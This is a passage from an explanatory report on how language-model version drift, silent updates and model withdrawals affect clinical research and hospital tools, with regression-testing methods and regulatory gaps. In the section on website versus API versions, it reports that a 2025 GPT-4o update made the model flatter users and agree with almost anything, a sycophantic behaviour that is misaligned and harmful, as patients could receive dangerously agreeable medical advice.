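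Before these summaries appeared, providers disclosed very little. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that the documents accompanying GPT-5 and Gemini 3 described the training data only very briefly. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic responded to California's own disclosure law with broad descriptions that don't identify specific datasets.

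OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* is dated 29 July 2026, and its summary for GPT-5.2 is dated a day later. In *Enforcement day is here!*, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin assessed 39 summaries from various providers and counted another 20 that were still missing. It found that many didn't make clear which models they covered. Google uses one document for a whole family of Gemini models, while Anthropic publishes separate summaries, which often show important differences between related models. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists models for which the lab could find no summary, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Terra.

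Even a complete summary of the training data would rarely show whether a model had seen a medical test set. MIMIC is available only under an agreement, so a provider might be able to describe it in general terms instead of naming it. If a crawler had picked up copied records from a small website, the domain would probably fall outside the top 10%. If the records came from a large code-sharing site, the summary would name the site but not the file.

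The size bands are too coarse to show whether a set of clinical notes was in the training data, either. Maynard, a blogger who compared the filings, reports that GPT-5.5 and the Gemini 3 Pro family are both in the top band for text, which starts at 10 trillion tokens and has no upper limit. If each discharge summary is roughly 3,000 tokens, the 267,284 that Wang used would total about 0.8 billion tokens, less than 1/12,000 of the smallest corpus in that band.

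## What happens when the provider changes or withdraws the model?

When a provider updates a model, its answers for some patients are likely to change, even if its overall accuracy does not. Once the provider withdraws a model, researchers can no longer rerun the studies that tested it. OpenAI has closed every dated version of GPT-4 to ordinary customers, and will close the last versions of GPT-4o to them on 14 January 2027.

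### What can change under one name

Version drift is a change in answers that happens because the provider has altered or replaced the model. In a chat product, answers can also change while the models stay the same, because the provider can change the hidden instructions, safety filters, web search tools, and the router that sends each question to a faster or slower model.

*Silent Updates* (2026) defines a silent update as a change to a deployed system that materially affects what users experience and is not publicly disclosed. By this definition, an unannounced new safety filter is a silent update even if the model's weights stay the same.

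Changes to GPT-5's router are easy to overlook. Cang, Ni and colleagues (2026) explain in *ChatGPT-5 versus other mainstream large language models* that GPT-5 chooses between a fast mode and a slower reasoning mode for each question. They tested it through the ChatGPT website in November 2025, so their scores depend on how often the router chose each mode at the time. The choice of mode can affect safety. In Lopez and colleagues' tests, a doctor's wrong suggestions misled GPT-5 more when it answered without reasoning. If OpenAI sent more questions to the fast mode, GPT-5 could become easier to mislead without any change to its weights. OpenAI also says in its *Model release notes* that it will keep adjusting how long its models think.

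Requesting a dated snapshot, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, avoids some of these changes, but usually only developers who use the programming interface can do so. OpenAI can point the shorter name, gpt-4o, at a different snapshot. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 through such a name twice, two months apart, and that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between the tests.

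*Artificial Intelligence for American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status Classification*, a study of four web chatbots in January 2026, could record only the names shown on screen, such as "ChatGPT-5.2 Plus". The website and the programming interface can also run different versions of a model under the same name. In 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter users and agree with almost anything they suggested. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* notes that this fault never reached the programming interface. A patient using the website could therefore have received dangerously agreeable advice, while a hospital tool using GPT-4o through the programming interface would have been unaffected.

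*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months to find out how common undisclosed changes are. The researchers recorded the probabilities each service gave for a single token, and treated a large, unusual shift as a sign that the service had changed. They concluded that undisclosed changes are pervasive, but had no official record to check this against. Such a shift also doesn't show whether medical answers got better or worse.

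### Studies that nobody can rerun

OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives a shutdown date for each snapshot. The table combines these dates with a newer list that OpenAI published in November 2026.

| Version | Study or tool that used it | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, November 2023 | Shmilovitch and colleagues, death after stroke | 26 March 2026 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | Patel and colleagues, death in hospital | 23 October 2026 |
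| GPT-4 Turbo, last version | Williams and colleagues, emergency decisions | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Zhu and colleagues; Turtel and colleagues | 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-4o, last versions | AI Consult, the tool in the Kenyan trial | 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-5.1, November 2025 | Jang and colleagues, death and sepsis | 1 April 2027 |

These dates apply to OpenAI's own service. Some of the teams used Microsoft's Azure, where Microsoft sets its own dates, which can be earlier. Microsoft's *Model retirements* lists 31 March 2026 as the retirement date for standard use of the first GPT-4o snapshot, nearly seven months before OpenAI withdrew it, with automatic upgrades starting on 9 March. A hospital that missed the notice could have ended up using a different model without realising it.

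Careful reporting doesn't keep a model available. *Multimodal GPT-5 for Predicting Poor Functional Outcomes After Intracerebral Hemorrhage*, a study of patients with bleeding in the brain, gives the exact GPT-5 snapshot, its settings and the week in August 2025 when the researchers ran it. The study came out in May 2026, and OpenAI will withdraw that snapshot from its own service seven months later.

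A clinic that wants to install AI Consult in 2027 will probably have to run it on a different model from the one used in the Kenyan trial. The trial's results would still be a reason to expect similar performance from the new version, but they would not be a direct test of it.

Customers may also have little time to prepare. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. However, it gave only three months' notice that the last GPT-4o versions would shut down on 14 October 2026. A complaint on OpenAI's developer forum describes this as "without required notice". When a model shuts down, so do any versions that hospitals have fine-tuned from it. OpenAI offers some customers dedicated capacity after the shutdown date.

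Chat users lost GPT-4o much earlier. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but left the programming interface unchanged. Business and education customers could still use it inside customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April (OpenAI, 2026, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

Even if the provider keeps a model available, a study is hard to repeat when its prompts or code are missing. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) cites a check of 18 software papers that had used OpenAI models and shared their materials. Only five had shared enough to rerun the study, and none of the reruns fully reproduced the original results. The rate may be higher or lower for medical papers.

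### The dispute over ChatGPT in 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou made version drift widely known with *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). They compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on seven tasks, including US medical licence questions. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4 recognised prime numbers nearly every time in March but got only 2.4% right in June, as Gizmodo reported.

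In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published on AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the test of whether GPT-4 could identify primes contained only prime numbers. The March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so the switch in guesses looked like a loss of ability. They argued that all the results were consistent with a change in behaviour and that none showed a loss of capability.

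Chen, Zaharia and Zou's current abstract reports that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composites fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. If half the numbers were prime, a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%. The June result is consistent with the criticism, but the March result suggests that the earlier version was doing more than guessing. The critics were right about the first test, but the newer figures make their wider claim less certain.

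A change in a model's behaviour can do a hospital as much damage as a loss of ability. GPT-4 also made more formatting mistakes in code in June than in March. If hospital software is built to read a single number and the model starts adding a sentence of explanation, an alarm that relies on that number may fail even if the model predicts as accurately as before.

These results are historical and don't show how often GPT-6 or Claude changes today. They did establish a useful method, which is to give two versions the same fixed set of questions and also measure how often a single version's answer changes when a question is repeated. In this study, the answer changed on 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions.

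### Medical tests repeated across versions

In a radiology study, researchers gave four chatbots the same training exam questions each month from November 2023 to January 2024. According to Health Imaging's *Experts highlight 'significant concerns' with fluctuating accuracy of popular large language models*, GPT-4's accuracy averaged 78% and fell by about 8% over the period. Claude's rose by 3%, while the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard went up and down. Three monthly scores are too few to distinguish a lasting change from ordinary variation between runs, and the researchers could not see whether the providers had changed anything.

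*Preliminary evaluation of ChatGPT model iterations in emergency department diagnostics* (Wang, Shue and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 OpenAI models in September 2024. Each model was given the doctors' first notes on 30 emergency patients, three times per patient, and asked for three possible diagnoses. The leading diagnosis was right in 47.8% of replies from one version of GPT-3.5 and in 60.0% from each of two newer models, chatgpt-4o-latest and o1-preview. But the newer models were no better at including the right diagnosis anywhere in the list. An older version of GPT-3.5 did this most often, in 80.0% of replies, compared with 78.9% and 74.4% for the two newer models.

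The paper reports the gain in leading diagnoses as highly significant (p < 0.01), but that finding is hard to extend to other patients. A gain of 12 percentage points is fewer than four patients out of 30, and by the paper's own calculation, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more. The p-value is probably low because the three repeats varied little, and it probably doesn't reflect how much results might differ with another 30 patients.

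Some errors persisted through every update. Nearly all 13 models left pneumonia off the list for three patients who had it without a fever. When the researchers changed the notes to show a temperature of 39 °C, chatgpt-4o-latest included it for all three.

According to OpenAI's dates, 11 of the 13 models have already been shut down and the other two will be in January 2027. The name of one of the best performers, chatgpt-4o-latest, always referred to whichever version was current, so nobody could have been sure of reproducing its result even before the shutdown.

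The most informative medical comparison keeps the input the same over 19 months, though its task isn't prediction. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews*, used 321 recorded calls with heart patients from one Chinese hospital. GPT-4 had to determine from the transcripts who was speaking and whether the patient had died, been in hospital, had surgery or taken medication.

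| GPT-4 tested in | Overall agreement with experts | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 87.5% | 96.1% | 90.8% |
| January 2024 | 83.4% | 94.7% | 80.8% |
| April 2025 | 87.3% | 91.7% | 97.5% |

Overall agreement was about the same in the first and last tests, but the share of "yes" answers that GPT-4 missed had roughly doubled, from 3.9% to 8.3%, while false positives had fallen from 9.2% to 2.5%. These two kinds of error have different consequences in a trial that counts deaths and operations. Shi and colleagues don't identify the exact snapshots, and some of the smaller differences could be variation within one version, but a swing in specificity from 80.8% to 97.5% is probably too large to explain that way.

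*Performance stability despite iteration* (Wang, Qin and Wu, 2026) found much smaller changes in total exam scores. The researchers gave the same 600 Chinese licensing questions to ChatGPT-4o in March 2025 and ChatGPT-5.2 in February 2026. ChatGPT's score rose from 523 to 536, which was not significant, and DeepSeek's went from 552 to 546. These totals don't show how many individual answers changed. ChatGPT's errors fell from 77 to 64, but the newer version may have corrected 13 errors and added none, or corrected all 77 and made 64 new ones.

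Individual answers changed more visibly when Effraimidis, Kasotas and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots about the same 12 cases of thyroid nodules or thyroid cancer in April 2024 and March 2025 (*Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules*). ChatGPT changed its answer on four cases, Copilot on five and Gemini on seven. The number of answers that matched the guidelines rose from eight to ten for both ChatGPT and Copilot and from five to six for Gemini, although some individual changes moved away from the guidelines. The researchers asked each question only once per date, so some of the same changes might have appeared between repeated runs on a single day.

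They also list GPT-3.5 as the only ChatGPT version, although Wang, Shue and colleagues had found by September 2024 that the web versions of GPT-3.5 were no longer accessible. The ChatGPT answers from March 2025 therefore probably came from another model, which is easy to miss when a website changes its model but keeps its name.

### How to test an update on old cases

A regression test reruns archived cases after a change to see what got worse. For example, a hospital could give 500 past cases with known right answers to the old and new versions of a model and compare the results.

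| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 395 | 30 |
| Old version wrong | 15 | 60 |

Accuracy falls from 85% (425 of 500 predictions correct) to 82% (410 of 500). There are only 15 fewer correct predictions, but the result changes for 45 patients.

McNemar's test uses only those 45. If the update made the model neither better nor worse overall, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction. With b answers going from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, the statistic is

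(b − c)² / (b + c) = (30 − 15)² / 45 = 5.0

This gives a p-value of about 0.025, so a split this uneven would be unusual by chance. The estimated loss is 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 5.6. With 100 cases and the same proportions, the split would be six to three. The statistic would then be 1.0 and the p-value about 0.32, so the problem could easily go undetected in a small archive.

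A reassuring result from McNemar's test can also mislead, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If 30 answers got worse and 30 got better, the statistic would be zero although 60 patients were affected. In *Temporal Reproducibility of Fracture Interpretation in Forensic Radiography* (2026), researchers showed three models the same bone images a month apart. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 13 decisions from right to wrong and 19 from wrong to right. The test found no significant shift, even though the two sets of decisions agreed only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.13). ChatGPT-5.2 was steadier, with 12 such changes.

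The hospital also needs to run the unchanged version twice for comparison, as in the tests with typing errors. If the two runs differ on 20 of the 500 cases, nearly half of the 45 changes may be ordinary variation.

The hospital then has to check which kinds of errors the update added and corrected. Suppose all 30 new errors are needless referrals and all 15 corrected ones are missed emergencies. If a needless referral counts as 1 point of harm and a missed emergency as 10, the update adds 30 points and removes 150, so it is a clear improvement despite the lower accuracy. If the new errors are missed emergencies and the corrected ones are needless referrals, it adds 300 points and removes 15.

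When a model predicts risks, the hospital should compare the old and new versions' AUROC, calibration and number of alarms on the same patients, not just how many answers each version gets right. If the new version ranks patients well but its predicted risks are too high or too low, the hospital should recalibrate it.

### What a hospital can do

The first step is to request a snapshot of the model and record everything that could affect the answer: the service, the prompt, the settings and any documents or search tools. Suzuki argues that a validation record naming only the model doesn't identify what was validated, because the same model can behave differently through different services.

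Before staff see any output, the hospital can run the model on current patients and compare its predictions with their outcomes. This catches problems that tests on archived records may miss, such as a new laboratory system that labels results differently. But it takes time. At a death rate of 2.6%, the hospital would need about 3,850 patients to observe 100 deaths. With the three months' notice that OpenAI gave for GPT-4o, a team predicting readmission within 30 days would have about two months to collect patients, because the last month would be needed for follow-up.

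Archived cases are useful for retesting a model because their outcomes are already known. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends that the hospital keep a small, fixed set of important cases and past failures, and rerun it whenever the model, the prompt, the search method or the underlying documents change. The rerun is meant to catch new factual errors and other breaches of the hospital's rules, so the wording of the answers doesn't have to stay the same.

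Chishti (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, suggests first writing down the rules an update must meet, then grouping the tests by type of risk and blocking the update until it passes. For an emergency tool, the rules might be that every reply contains a usable number, that no more than two of 100 archived emergencies fall below the alarm threshold, and that the average stated risk stays close to the death rate. Chishti's exploratory tests on several model versions found declines in particular risk areas that did not show in the overall scores. But a customer can block an update only while the old version still runs. After the shutdown date, the customer has to choose between the new version, another provider and no model.

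The hospital should keep its prompts and test cases on its own systems. OpenAI scheduled its testing platform and stored, reusable prompts to shut down on 30 November 2026, so customers who relied on them had to move their tests as well as their models. The recommended replacement can also change. In August 2026, OpenAI advised GPT-5 users to move to GPT-5.6 Sol, but by November it was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol. A hospital that had promptly validated GPT-5.6 Sol would have found that OpenAI no longer recommended it as the replacement.

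After the switch, staff can check for problems before the outcomes are known. A sudden change in the number of alarms per 100 patients, the average stated risk or the share of unusable replies is a reason to investigate. Where a service reveals word probabilities, staff can use the method from *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* to monitor for hidden changes for an estimated $0.14 a year. The provider isn't always responsible for these changes. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a 2026 review of AI in laboratory medicine, warns that new analysers, reference ranges or patient groups can also make an earlier validation out of date. It recommends keeping these local changes separate from the provider's.

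The last precaution is a fallback that staff know how to use. It might be a published bedside score, a simple model trained on the hospital's own records or a second language model that has already passed the same tests. If nobody has tried the fallback since it was installed, it is unlikely to help when the main service stops.

### What reporting guidelines and device rules leave uncovered

TRIPOD-LLM adapts TRIPOD, a medical reporting guideline for prediction models, to language models. Researchers who follow it report the model's name, version and settings, so readers can connect a result to a snapshot. That would fix the problem in many of the papers that name only "ChatGPT". But TRIPOD-LLM covers only reporting, so it doesn't require anyone to repeat the test after an update or the provider to keep the old version available. Baltes and colleagues recommend that software researchers also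 test an open model as a baseline, which would keep at least part of a study repeatable.

The rules for medical devices go further, but they depend on what the maker says the software is for. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act exempts some decision-support software from device regulation. Among other conditions, the software must support a health professional who can independently review the basis for its recommendation, so software that advises patients doesn't qualify. A language model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, so it is debatable whether the explanation is enough for such a review.

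If the software is a medical device, its maker can agree on certain future changes with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in advance. A predetermined change control plan describes the changes, how the maker will test them and what effects they could have. The maker then doesn't need a new application for each change that follows the plan. Such a plan suits a scheduled move from one model snapshot to the next, checked with a fixed regression test and a pass mark. It doesn't work for updates the provider makes without notice, because the device maker can't describe or test them beforehand.

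In the European Union, an outside body must assess most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The EU's AI Act adds duties for such software, but these have yet to take effect. Once they do, a substantial modification will require a new assessment, unless the maker set out the change in advance for a system that continues to learn. It isn't clear that this exception covers a supplier replacing one finished model with another.

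Device makers also have to validate the software they use in their quality systems, both when they first use it and when it changes. Suzuki traces this duty to ISO 13485, an international standard that American device regulations incorporate. The duty applies to device makers, so it doesn't protect a hospital whose staff use a chatbot directly.

The largest gap in these rules is the everyday use of general-purpose chatbots. A doctor who pastes a patient's record into one is using a product that its provider doesn't sell as a medical device. No device regulator has assessed the current version for that purpose, and none has to assess the next one. Even for approved devices, the rules don't guarantee that the underlying model will remain available.

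### Freezing an open model

A hospital that downloads an open-weight model can keep the same version for as long as it likes, and other researchers can download that version to check the hospital's results. Zhu and colleagues' results for DeepSeek on clinical notes suggest that an open-weight model need not predict much worse than a proprietary one.

The benefit of an open model depends on who runs it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* also found undisclosed changes in open models that outside companies host. A hospital that uses such a service therefore still faces part of the problem, though it can move the same weights elsewhere.

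A model run locally can still give different answers if the hardware or software changes. Suzuki got identical replies with the same type of graphics processor and the same software configuration, but changing either one altered some outputs. A hospital that replaces a failed processor with a newer type should therefore rerun its archived cases, just as it would after a provider's update.

The main cost of hosting a model is the hardware, which depends on the model's size. Suzuki ran a model with 31 billion parameters on a single processor, while DeepSeek-V3.1 has 671 billion. At one byte per parameter, its weights alone take up 671 gigabytes and need at least nine processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The hospital also needs staff to secure the system, repair it and be on call at night, which a small clinic may not be able to afford.

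Smaller models cost less but can be less consistent. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked open models each multiple-choice question ten times. Small models, with two to eight billion parameters, typically gave the same answer at least nine times on 50% to 85% of questions. Three medium-sized models did so on 96% to 99% of general knowledge questions at their best settings. Inconsistency matters less if the hospital uses fixed settings that remove the randomness, but small models also tend to know less medicine.

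Training on local data can make up for that on a narrow task. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a small open model, to read their telephone interviews. Its agreement with the experts rose from 72.5% to 93.7%, compared with 87.6% for GPT-4 with its best prompt. The comparison favours the local model, because GPT-4 had no training for the task. The local model's weights also stay fixed until someone changes them. To train it, the team needed 1,046 interviews labelled by experts, more than 19,000 additional examples generated from them, and six graphics processors.

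A frozen model still becomes outdated, because its training data contain no guidelines published after its release and the hospital's patients and laboratory methods change. The hospital will eventually have to replace it and run the same tests that an OpenAI customer would, but it can choose the date and keep the old version running until the new one passes.
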